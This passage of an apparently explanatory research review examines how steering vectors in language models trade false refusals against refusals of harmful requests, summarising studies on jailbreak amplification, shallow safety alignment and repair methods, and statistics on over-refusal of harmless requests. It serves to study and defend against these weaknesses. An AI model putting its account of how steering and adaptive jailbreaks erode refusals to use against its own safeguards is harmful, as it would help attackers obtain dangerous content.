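None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, and Goyal and Daumé cite computing cost as the reason. Li and colleagues' results suggest that size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. They tested four Qwen2.5 models with two simple attacks and measured how far steering moved the attack success rate in either direction. For one attack, the average shift was 3 points at 3 billion parameters, 8 at 7 billion, 16 at 14 billion and 18 at 32 billion. For the other, it peaked at 21 points at 14 billion and was 13 at 32 billion. These vectors were not fixes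 for false refusals, and even 32 billion parameters is small for a commercial model, so it remains unknown how much such fixes would weaken refusals of harmful requests in a large deployed system.

The 25 prefixes were also known attacks, fixed in advance and not adjusted to exploit the steering. An attacker who searches for prompts that work on the steered model could succeed more often than these prefixes did, and *Steering Externalities* (2026) considers automated attacks for that reason.

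## A vector that makes the model more compliant: Steering Externalities

In *Steering Externalities*, published in February 2026, Xiong, He and colleagues tested steered models against automated attacks that revise a harmful request based on the model's replies. They imagine a developer who adds a steering vector to make a chat model more helpful and then offers the model as a service. The attacker can send requests and read replies but can't see or change the vector.

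To build the vector, Xiong and colleagues took 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and paired each with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They used principal component analysis to find the direction that best separated the model's activations for the two kinds of opening, and oriented it towards compliance. They then added the vector at nine layers with a strength of about 1.3. The method has no gate, so it adds the vector at the same strength for every request.

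The choice of steering strength probably exaggerates how much the vector weakens refusals of harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues compared several strengths on Llama 3 8B, looking for one that kept the quality of ordinary answers at the original level and gave a low refusal rate on harmful questions from SorryBench, a safety benchmark. A careful developer would want to keep those refusals and might choose a lower strength.

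### A small measured benefit and a large cost

The table shows how the compliance vector affects three models. The refusal rates come from 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the attack success rates from 400 HarmBench requests, either plain or disguised by an automated attack called CoP.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Attack success, plain | Attack success, CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 0% → 16% | 77% → 94.25% |
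| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% | 71% → 81.25% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71% → 93.5% |

(The paper's text rounds the highest rate up to 95% and elsewhere mentions 99%, which none of its tables supports.)

Llama 3 had almost no room to improve on harmless requests. With the vector, it refused two fewer out of 100, but answered 154 of 400 plain harmful requests, up from 8. Gemma improved most, refusing 17 fewer harmless requests, but it answered 102 plain harmful ones, up from 13. GPT-4 rated ordinary answers at least slightly better on all three models, so the vector doesn't seem to have made the models worse in general.

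The evidence that the vector weakens refusals of harmful requests is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces false refusals. Alpaca isn't a benchmark of false refusals, so the vector might reduce refusals of pseudo-harmful requests by far more than the table suggests. Xiong and colleagues didn't test it on XSTest or OR-Bench. Their refusal judge is also doubtful. It classified 25% of unmodified Llama 3's responses to harmful SorryBench questions as refusals, while a second judge classified 86% as refusals. If the first judge misses that many refusals, it may have missed some on Alpaca too. Steering lowered the SorryBench refusal rate under both judges, to 11% and 30% respectively.

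The losses on plain requests are much larger than those Goyal and Daumé found, which never exceeded 10 points. One likely reason is that Xiong and colleagues steered nine layers, while Goyal and Daumé describe steering one layer at one token position. Goyal and Daumé also used older models and a steering strength that favoured fewer refusals.

### Whether steering amplifies an attack

Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a force multiplier for jailbreaks. But the vector raised attack success by no more percentage points under CoP than on plain requests, except on Llama 2, where the increase under CoP was about one point larger. On Llama 3, it added 10 points under CoP and 36.5 on plain requests. CoP alone already succeeded on more than 70% of requests, which left little room for an increase.

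A fairer check assumes that the attack and the vector overcome refusals independently. On Llama 2, CoP alone fails on 23% of requests and the vector alone on 84%. Both would then fail on 0.23 × 0.84, or 19%, so the combination would succeed on 81%. The actual rate was 94%. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts 78%, against an actual 93.5%. For Llama 3, it predicts 82%, which almost exactly matches the measured rate. So the vector amplified the attack on two of the three models. The Llama 3 result is unstable, however, because the same combination of model, compliance vector and attack succeeded on 93% of requests when Xiong and colleagues compared the compliance vector with a more cautious one called STEER-BIND.

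A test with one fixed prompt per request can understate the danger of steering, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt on a request has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If steering raises the chance per attempt to 10%, the attacker's overall chance rises to 88%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent.

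Xiong and colleagues also tried two other automated attacks, PAIR and TAP, on Llama 2. With steering, the success rate rose from 10% to 20% for PAIR and from 20% to 34% for TAP. These tests used only 50 requests, so the increases amount to 5 and 7 extra successes. Neither increase is statistically significant if the samples are treated as independent. The increases agree with the CoP results but would be weak evidence alone.

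The three main models date from 2023 and 2024, but a smaller test with 50 requests used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The compliance vector raised the number of successful attacks from 0 to 3 on plain requests and from 31 to 42 under CoP. On a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had retrained to resist jailbreaks, the number rose from 0 to 1 on plain requests and from 26 to 35 under CoP.

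### The cost of asking for JSON

A compliance vector aims to reduce refusals, so it is not surprising that some justified ones disappear. For comparison, Xiong and colleagues built a vector to make models answer in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. They took 400 requests and averaged the difference in activations between each request with an instruction to use JSON and the same request without it. If u is that average scaled to length 1, the steering is

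h′ = h + (z − h·u)u

where z is the average position along u of the requests that asked for JSON. It follows that h′·u = z for every request. Like ablation, this erases the differences between requests along u, including any that helped the model recognise harmful ones.

| Model | Valid JSON | Attack success, plain | Attack success, CoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 88.75% |
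| Llama 3 8B | 63% → 69% | 2% → 20% | 71% → 79.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 69% → 81% | 3.25% → 15.5% | 71% → 90.25% |

On plain requests, the JSON vector did between half and three quarters as much damage as the compliance vector, although its training data contained no refusals. Side effects this unrelated to the target are not unusual. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found that steering models to hallucinate less also shifted the political opinions they agreed with, by up to 25% towards the right in one case and 28% towards the left in another.

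Two things make the JSON result less certain. Steering Externalities doesn't report what happens when a developer asks for JSON in the prompt instead of using the vector, so the format itself may cause some of the loss in safety. The size of the loss also depends on the test. On SorryBench, JSON steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate by only 2 or 3 points, depending on the judge, compared with the 18-point rise in attack success on HarmBench.

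### Why the first few tokens matter

Xiong and colleagues trace both results to the start of the reply. The probability of any reply can be split into two factors:

P(reply) = P(first k tokens) × P(remaining tokens, given the first k)

Safety training may mainly change how a reply begins, which researchers call shallow safety alignment. If so, a vector that makes the reply open with "Sure" or a JSON bracket instead of an apology can prevent a refusal without changing anything else. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for this shallowness. Models tend to continue consistently with what they have already written, so once a refusal has begun, its later tokens are already likely. Training therefore has little to correct in those tokens and mostly changes the opening.

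To test the idea, Xiong and colleagues measured how much steering changed the model's predictions at each position in the reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and steering changes these to 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55 with natural logarithms. If steering changed the split only to 88% and 12%, the divergence would be about 0.002.

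To compare the models on harmful replies, Xiong and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer the HarmBench requests and kept 125 replies that a classifier judged harmful. They then computed the KL divergence between the original and steered versions of Llama 3 and Gemma at each token of these replies. With both vectors, the divergence was highest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly settled at a lower level.

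This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. KL divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction, so a peak doesn't show that "Sorry" became less likely, although the example replies in the paper suggest it did. Both models are also given the same harmful reply up to each token, so by the tenth token even the original model is continuing an answer that has already begun, and steering has less to change. A more direct test would steer only part of the reply. If the opening decides the outcome, steering only the first few tokens should reduce safety nearly as much as steering all of them, and steering only the later ones should reduce it very little. Xiong and colleagues don't report such a test.

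Other work suggests that the explanation won't apply equally to every model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. The changes from that training are spread over the assessment and peak near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks how strongly reasoning models' activations point along a refusal vector. In one of two models, this alignment fell noticeably around the first generated token even for harmless requests, so a drop there doesn't necessarily mean that a refusal has failed.

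### The boundary in the t-SNE plot

Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. They plotted activations from layer 30 of Llama 3 using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and drew a straight line between the harmful and harmless requests. After steering with the compliance vector, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, compared with 58.2% for the JSON vector.

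These percentages are weak evidence. t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so a straight line in the plot doesn't correspond to any fixed boundary in the model. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and call the line illustrative. The percentages also don't track the harm done, since they are nearly equal for the two vectors, while attack success on plain requests was 38.5% with one and 20% with the other. Finally, the plot compares steered harmful requests with unsteered harmless ones. The compliance vector would move the harmless requests too, perhaps leaving the two groups as far apart as before.

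Xiong and colleagues could have run a better test. They had trained linear classifiers on the full activations, and these separated harmful from harmless requests accurately across the layers. Running the same classifiers on steered activations of both kinds would show whether the difference remains after steering. It may, because in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) the directions for compliance and for perceived harmfulness had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so a push towards compliance need not change the model's representation of harm much.

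### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict the loss?

Developers would benefit from knowing which vectors are dangerous before running any attacks. *Steering Vector Safety Gap*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's database of language-model vulnerabilities, says that vectors weaken safety when they point against the refusal direction. The entry isn't independent evidence, because its only research source is Li and colleagues' study of steering vectors for other traits, and it notes that no independent reproduction is documented. It also says that steering can shift refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%, but in the study that figure is the largest fall in attack success.

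The study itself does find that overlap predicts the loss. For nine vectors per model, Li and colleagues compared the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction with this measure of harm:

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

Qwen2.5 3B, the one model that did not fit the pattern under the prefix-injection attack, did fit it in the other two tests. Across all six models, the correlation between similarity and slope ranged from −0.78 to −0.96 on plain harmful requests and from −0.80 to −0.99 under an attack called refusal suppression. The size of the effect varied much more between models. Under prefix injection, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 instead of 0 would be expected to add about 4 points of attack success per unit of strength in Llama 2 7B, but 19 points in Qwen2.5 32B.

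Overlap seems to matter for false refusals as well. Of the two vectors Li and colleagues plotted for the Qwen models, the one that pointed against the refusal direction lowered false refusals as its strength increased, and the one that pointed along it raised them sharply. If this holds generally, a vector that reduces false refusals by opposing the refusal direction will tend to weaken justified refusals for the same reason. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector is probably of this kind, since it separates refusals from helpful answers, but they don't report how much it or the JSON vector overlaps with the refusal direction.

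The slope captures only effects that reverse when the vector is reversed. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B could make it less safe in both directions. The success rate of the AutoDAN attack rose by 29.9 points at strength 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. The slope in that case is only 2.1, which would make the steering look almost harmless.

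Li and Kasneci also tested whether removing the overlap makes a vector safe. They used vectors for three traits, including power-seeking, and averaged attack success over plain requests and six attacks. For the last column, they instead removed a direction trained to restore refusals of harmful requests without losing the vector's intended effect or adding false refusals.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
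|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the increase on Qwen2.5 14B, but about 13% to 15% on the other two models. Removing the trained direction undid nearly all of the increase, or more than all of it. As in the study by Li and colleagues, most of the damage came from parts of the vectors other than the refusal direction. Developers have good reason to distrust a vector that overlaps strongly with the refusal direction, but they can't treat a weak overlap as evidence that a vector is safe.

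The trained direction may also work less well on a vector meant to reduce false refusals because that vector, unlike one for power-seeking, must keep some of its effect on refusal to be useful.

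## Steering designed to keep refusals of harmful requests

Several teams have tried to design steering methods that reduce false refusals without weakening refusals of harmful requests. Energy Landscape Steering replaces the fixed vector with an adjustment that depends on the activation. STEER-BIND, constrained ablation and OPIUM keep a fixed vector but change which one the developer adds. The team that designed each method also ran its tests, and no team's paper includes tests of any of the other three methods.

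### How Energy Landscape Steering works

Jiang, Ou and colleagues proposed Energy Landscape Steering (ELS) in October 2025. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, published their paper in July 2026 as *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*. They were promoting ELS as a competing method when they compared CAST and AdaSteer.

Jiang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful medical prompts and sorted the replies with a phrase search. They counted answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones as good, and false refusals and harmful compliance as bad. For each layer of the model, they then trained a small separate network that turns an activation h into one number, its energy E(h). Training minimises

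L = −log [exp(−E(g)/τ) / (exp(−E(g)/τ) + sum over all b of exp(−E(b)/τ))]

where g is an activation from a good reply, each b is an activation from a bad reply, and τ is 0.1. The loss approaches zero when g has much lower energy than every b. With a single bad example, equal energies give a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 0.2 gives 0.13.

While the model writes, ELS moves its activations towards lower energy:

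h′ = h − η∇E(h)

The gradient ∇E(h) points in the direction where energy rises fastest, and η sets the step size. For Llama 3.1 8B, ELS steers 15 layers and takes three steps at every token, with η = 0.1.

ELS can steer requests differently only because its energy function is nonlinear. If the energy were linear, E(h) = w·h, its gradient would be w for every request, and ELS would be an ordinary steering vector without a gate.

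As an example with invented numbers, suppose an activation is a single number x, the model refuses whenever x exceeds 0.8, and E(x) = x²(x − 3)². This energy is lowest at 0, where the model answers harmless requests, and at 3, where it refuses harmful ones. The table shows two steps with η = 0.1.

| Request | x before | Gradient | x after | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
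| Pseudo-harmful | 1 | 4 | 0.08 | Answers |
| Disguised harmful, well hidden | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.51 | Answers |
| Disguised harmful, poorly hidden | 2 | −4 | 2.92 | Refuses |
| Plain harmful | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |

ELS corrects the false refusal and leaves the ordinary harmless and plain harmful requests alone. It also pushes the poorly hidden request further into refusal, which a fixed vector that loosens refusal can't do. But the well-hidden request lies on the same side of the hill as the pseudo-harmful one, so ELS makes the model answer a request it would otherwise have refused. How often this happens depends on how well the energy model separates the two kinds of request.

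The training labels may limit that separation. The paper's example of a harmless training prompt is a question about how to break into a network and distribute patients' private health information. If the dataset really labels this prompt harmless, ELS treats refusing it as an error to correct.

### Results on plain requests

The table shows the share of requests each model answered before and after ELS. The last column covers 512 plain harmful requests.

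| Model | OR-Bench (hard) | XSTest harmless | JailbreakBench | Other plain harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 82.6% | 85.2% → 97.6% | 10% → 10% | 10.7% → 9.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 78.4% | 13.6% → 72.0% | 3% → 3% | 1.6% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.5% → 97.2% | 94.6% → 96.4% | 49% → 43% | 61.5% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% → 80.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% | 12% → 11% | 28.3% → 23.9% |
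| Qwen3 14B | 81.1% → 84.8% | 95.2% → 96.4% | 14% → 10% | 20.1% → 18.9% |

ELS matched or beat every other activation fix in the comparison on all of these tests except XSTest with Qwen3 8B, where the others scored up to 1.2 points higher. Compliance with harmful requests rose only on Llama 2, from about 8 to 13 of the 512 requests. Single vector ablation raised that model's compliance to about 28 requests (5.5%), and the model answered fewer OR-Bench requests than it did with ELS. The gains don't depend on medical training data. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the energy models on 2,000 prompts from a general safety dataset, Llama 3.1 answered 83.7% of the OR-Bench requests and 9% of the JailbreakBench requests.

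The researchers scored replies with the same kind of phrase search that they had used to label the training data. This is a weakness, because ELS may have learned partly to avoid or produce stock refusal phrases. Surprisingly, all five models also had the same scores with and without ELS, to one decimal place, on two tests of general ability, MMLU and the science test ARC-C. Changing activations in 3 to 20 layers at every token would normally alter at least a few answers. With the other training data, Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell by 1.4 points.

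### Results under jailbreaks

For Llama 3.1 8B, Jiang and colleagues also report attack success rates on four sets of disguised requests.

| Test set | No fix | ELS |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| HarmBench with attacks | 65.4% | 28.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 20.7% |
| DAN | 53.3% | 37.2% |

If these figures hold, ELS reduced both false refusals and jailbreaks, whereas all five methods Goyal and Daumé tested made jailbreaks more successful. The energy models are trained on medical prompts by default, so the attacks were probably new to them. However, the attacks were fixed prompts that did not adapt to ELS.

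The two columns may come from different set-ups. The unmodified model answers 94% of XSTest's harmless questions in this comparison but 85.2% in the earlier table, while ELS scores 97.6% in both. The paper lists 78 DAN prompts, and the ELS rate matches 29 successes out of 78, but no whole number of successes gives the baseline's 53.3%. The baseline could be an average over several runs, or it could come from another test with a different judge, in which case some of the apparent protection would come from the change of test.

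Jiang and colleagues also tested attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. For X-Teaming, they used 50 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, with ten attack plans for each and three turns per plan. ELS had the lowest attack success rate of the methods they compared. They say the energy models were not trained on such attacks. They call the experiment a test of transferability, which suggests they prepared the conversations in advance instead of letting the attacker respond to ELS.

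The second test, SafeDialBench, used 60 conversations, ten on each of six topics such as privacy and aggression. Jiang and colleagues report better resilience here too, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, scored only how well the model identified unsafe content. A model can point out a risk and still provide the harmful information, so this score can't replace an attack success rate.

### The running cost of ELS

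ELS raised the average time per prompt on Llama 3.1 from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds, about 3%, with no change in peak memory. CAST, AdaSteer and single vector ablation took 1.76 to 1.80 seconds in the same test. That ranking is odd because subtracting one vector requires far less arithmetic than ELS, and developers can build the ablation into the weights so that it adds no computation at run time. Based on the published settings, ELS's energy models should need roughly 14% as many multiplications per token as Llama 3.1. Differences in reply length or code quality may explain the timings. The overhead of ELS is probably acceptable, but the test doesn't establish that it is lower than that of simpler fixes.

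ELS doesn't update while it runs, so developers must retrain its energy models when new attacks appear. Jiang and colleagues say this takes minutes.

### STEER-BIND: harmful prompts in the training data

The remaining methods start with a vector that has already weakened refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong and colleagues tried to repair their compliance vector by deriving it from a mixture of harmless instructions and harmful prompts. They call the result STEER-BIND and describe the work as preliminary.

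STEER-BIND reportedly resisted both plain harmful requests and adaptive jailbreaks better than the original vector did, while preserving that vector's benefit on harmless requests. The jailbreak test is demanding in one respect, because the attack writes and revises its prompts in response to the steered model, so the training data can't have contained them.

However, the compliance vector had weakened refusals so much that a repaired vector could improve on it considerably and still leave the model much less safe than it was without steering. On Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector's result under the CoP attack differed by about 12 points between two experiments, so a 10-point improvement would be hard to interpret. This model also rarely refused harmless requests even without steering, so there is little benefit on those requests to preserve.

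Goyal and Daumé also found that adding refused harmful requests to the training data did little to protect most of their methods against jailbreaks.

### Constrained ablation: learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci developed the trained direction that undid nearly all the damage from vectors for traits such as power-seeking. Their 2026 paper is listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. They call the method CAST, but "constrained ablation" is clearer because Lee and colleagues' unrelated gate is also called CAST.

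The method searches for a direction r of length 1 and removes it from the steering vector v:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

It then scales v′ back to the length of v. To choose r, the researchers minimise a safety loss on harmful requests, which uses only the refusal tokens from the KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = sum over refusal tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

Here P is the unsteered model and Q is the model with the repaired vector. If the unsteered model gives its only refusal token a probability of 0.9 and the repaired version gives it 0.6, the loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.36. If the repaired version gives it 0.95 instead, the loss is about −0.05. Training can therefore make refusals stronger than they were before any steering, which helps explain why attack success on the two Qwen models fell below its original level.

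Two constraints stop the search from making the model refuse everything. On prompts about the target trait, the repaired vector must produce nearly the same output as the original one. On harmless requests, it must not make refusal tokens more likely than they are without steering. The weight on each constraint grows while the search violates that constraint and shrinks otherwise. With a corrigibility vector, which makes a model more willing to accept correction or shutdown, false refusals on Llama 3.1 8B rose by 13 points without the second constraint and by 50 points without either.

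Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part, but their search shows only that a safer vector with a similar effect exists. The original vector need not contain one isolated harmful component, because removing a single direction and rescaling can turn it into any vector of the same length less than 90° away. For any such target, the part of the original vector perpendicular to the target lies along a single direction. Removing that direction leaves only the part along the target, and rescaling restores the length. This also explains why removing two, four or eight directions brought no clear benefit, since the search could reach all the same vectors by removing one.

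### Attacks seen and unseen during training

Li and Kasneci trained the direction on plain harmful requests and on three fixed jailbreak templates. They tested it on those templates and on GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, three automated attacks not used in training. The table shows the change in attack success compared with the unsteered model, in percentage points, averaged over the three attacks in each group and over vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness.

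| Model | Seen attacks, original vector | Seen attacks, repaired | Unseen attacks, original vector | Unseen attacks, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +15.2 | −7.8 | +9.1 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +20.6 | −5.4 | +20.5 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +11.3 | +0.4 | +11.6 | +1.2 |

The repair also works well against unseen attacks, although on the two larger models it works slightly better against the seen ones. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all search for prompts that work on a particular model, and Li and Kasneci call them adaptive. In describing their set-up, they don't say whether they repeated the search on each repaired model or reused prompts from an earlier search, which would be an easier test for the repair.

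Some results at higher strengths were also weaker than the averages. At a steering strength of 1.5, three times the strength used in training, the repaired corrigibility vector still raised attack success on Llama 3.1 by 12.5 points under one of the seen templates, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

### What happens to the reduction in false refusals

None of these three vectors was meant to reduce false refusals, but all of them did on Llama 3.1. The table shows the change in the false refusal rate on XSTest, in percentage points, at a strength of 1.

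| Vector | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | −5.6 | −1.8 |
| Power-seeking | −2.4 | +0.2 |
| Self-awareness | −4.4 | −0.2 |

On average, only about 15% of the reduction survived the repair. (Another table in the paper gives −1.8 for both versions of the corrigibility vector, so one of the two figures for the original is probably wrong.)

This loss follows from the constraint on false refusals, which only forbids an increase over the unsteered model. A repaired vector can therefore cancel the entire reduction in false refusals and still satisfy the constraint. Someone repairing a fix for false refusals could instead make the reduction the target effect by putting pseudo-harmful requests in the set on which the output must stay the same. The search would then have to keep the model answering these requests while restoring refusals of harmful ones that resemble them. Li and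 Kasneci's experiments don't test this harder case.

### OPIUM: matching a safer model

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, compare activations instead of output probabilities. They look for a new vector v, of the same length as the original vector v₀, that minimises

L = |z(a, v) − z(a, v₀)|² + λ|z(b, v) − z(b, 0)|²

Here z(x, v) is the activation at the last token of prompt x in a later layer when the developer adds v in an earlier one. The prompts a are ones where the original vector is useful, and the prompts b are harmful requests. The first term preserves the original vector's effect on a, and the second keeps the activations on b close to their unsteered values.

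A single vector can do both only because the layers in between are non-linear. If they were linear, adding v would shift the later activation by the same amount for every prompt. The full original shift would be best for the first term, and no shift would be best for the second. Ignoring the fixed length, the best compromise would be 1/(1 + λ) of the original shift, or one sixteenth at λ = 15. In practice, raising λ from 1 to 25 left the measured effect of a survival-instinct vector on Llama 3.1 8B almost unchanged.

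Aravindan and colleagues used only 32 prompts of each kind for these repairs. On Qwen2.5 7B, a corrigibility vector had raised compliance with plain HarmBench requests from 28.7% to 45%. The repair lowered it to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on which later layer they used for matching. With two of the four layers they tried, the model still complied more often than it did without steering, and they acknowledge having no principled way to choose a layer. On Llama 3.1, the repaired vectors brought compliance below the unsteered rate at every layer they tested.

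These tests included no jailbreaks, and the harmful prompts for training and testing came from separate parts of HarmBench. The two kinds of prompt were also much easier to tell apart than pseudo-harmful and harmful requests are, because one kind consisted of multiple-choice questions about an AI's attitudes and the other of harmful instructions.

### Strengthening refusal while sparing harmless requests

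Aravindan and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to that harder case, but it starts with a vector that strengthens refusal and uses OPIUM to reduce the false refusals the vector causes. The harmless requests came from FalseReject, a benchmark of false refusals.

| Model | Version | Harmless: full answer | Harmless: outright refusal | Plain harmful: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No steering | 56.3% | 4.7% | 32.5% |
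| | Refusal vector | 38.4% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| | OPIUM | 61.3% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 43.7% | 43.4% | 25.3% |
| | Refusal vector | 39.0% | 48.1% | 15.3% |
| | OPIUM | 41.0% | 45.9% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM gave more full answers than the unsteered model and complied with fewer harmful requests, but it kept only 27% of the refusal vector's safety gain. It also refused slightly more harmless requests outright than the unsteered model, so the increase in full answers came from partial answers becoming full ones. On Llama, it kept half of the safety gain and undid a little under half of the loss in full answers. The safety gain on Qwen is uncertain because it is 5 points, and the unsteered model's rate on 320 HarmBench requests differs by almost 4 points between the paper's two experiments.

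AlphaSteer, which Sheng, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to avoid the false refusals from the start. Instead of adding the same vector to every activation, it computes the push from the activation:

h′ = h + λMh

The matrix M is chosen so that Mh is close to zero for harmless requests and points towards refusal for harmful ones. Because M is linear, Mh is also close to zero for any activation that is a combination of the harmless examples' activations. The steering therefore adds no protection against a jailbreak that produces such an activation, and it may wrongly push a pseudo-harmful request towards refusal if the request differs from the examples.

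Jiang and colleagues included AlphaSteer in their comparison of fixes for false refusals, presumably with its steering direction reversed. On Llama 2, it raised the share of hard OR-Bench requests answered from 14.8% to 75%, but it also raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 1.6% to 6.4%. On Llama 3.1, compliance with plain harmful requests barely changed, from 10.7% to 11.1%.

*TERM* also aims to strengthen refusal without affecting harmless requests. In its plots, some jailbreaks overlap with harmless requests. If they also overlap in the full activations, a method that doesn't steer activations in the harmless region won't steer those jailbreaks either.

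## Retraining compared with inference-time fixes

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model new ways of telling pseudo-harmful requests from harmful ones. An inference-time fix mostly relies on the distinctions the model already makes. Some researchers also expect retraining to be more durable. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes some inference-time fixes as brittle when the kind of request changes.

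However, durability can mean at least four things: that the model keeps refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks, over a long conversation, after someone fine-tunes it for another purpose, or after the developer moves to a new version. A fix that is durable in one sense may not be in another, and researchers have mostly tested durability under jailbreaks.

### FalseReject: training on two readings of a request

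*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 16,000 requests, in 44 categories, that sound harmful but aren't. One language model wrote the requests, and a second judged whether they were actually harmful. The first model used this feedback to make its next attempt more convincing. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. About 15,000 requests are for training. The other 1,100 are for testing, and human annotators checked them.

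The training replies set out a harmless and a harmful reading of the request, answer the harmless one in detail and explain the risks of the harmful one. A second version, for reasoning models, adds a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of five base models, which had learned to continue text but had no chat or safety training. One copy was trained on 12,000 general examples, and the other on general examples plus 1,300 from FalseReject. The table compares the two copies for models without a reasoning step. It shows the share of acceptable replies, counting a partial answer that leaves out harmful content as acceptable for both harmless and harmful requests.

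| Model | FalseReject test (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | SorryBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.1% → 95.6% | 92.0% → 95.5% | 90.4% → 92.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.4% → 97.1% | 94.9% → 97.4% | 94.4% → 94.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6% → 98.7% | 98.1% → 99.0% | 94.0% → 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% → 99.2% | 99.4% → 100% | 91.8% → 94.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% → 98.8% | 99.4% → 99.7% | 94.7% → 95.6% |

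After training on FalseReject, false refusals nearly disappeared, and safety improved slightly in most cases. But the scoring suits the training unusually well, because FalseReject teaches models to reply cautiously and cover two readings of a request. A model that gave the same reply of that kind to every request could score close to 100% on all three tests, so the scores don't show how useful the answers are. FalseReject's own test requests also come from the same process as its training requests. Gains were smaller on the hard OR-Bench prompts, at 24 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 20 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 34 and 41 on FalseReject's test.

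Reasoning models started with the opposite problem, answering too many harmful requests. After training on general reasoning examples alone, they gave acceptable replies to 71% to 97% of the harmless requests, but to only 17% to 67% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Adding FalseReject to the training data raised the AdvBench range to between 98% and 100%, so for most of these models the dataset mainly improved safety.

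Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran attacks on three of the models without a reasoning step, using 200 harmful prompts. AutoDAN appears twice because they tested two variants.

| Model | GCG | Prefilling | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.5% → 45.5% | 33.5% → 27.5% | 79.0% → 75.5% | 87.0% → 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.5% → 46.0% | 40.0% → 31.5% | 87.5% → 86.5% | 91.0% → 90.0% |
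| Gemma 2 2B | not reported | 49.0% → 48.5% | 84.0% → 79.5% | 86.0% → 79.0% |

Attack success fell in all eleven comparisons, by an average of 3.7 points. No single difference is statistically significant if the samples are treated as independent, and the smallest differences are equivalent to one prompt. Still, there is no sign that fewer false refusals came with more successful jailbreaks. The models were far from robust, since AutoDAN attacks still succeeded on at least 75% of prompts.

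The comparison also differs from the usual one for an inference-time fix, because both copies started as base models. The experiment tests whether adding FalseReject improves a training mixture. It doesn't show how well the data would correct a chat model that already had extensive safety training.

### ACTOR: retraining one layer

ACTOR, the method that Dabas and colleagues propose, starts with an existing chat model and borrows its training signal from steering. They compute the usual difference in means between 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests, at the middle layer where the two groups separate best. They then train the weights of that layer to move each request's activation a towards a target:

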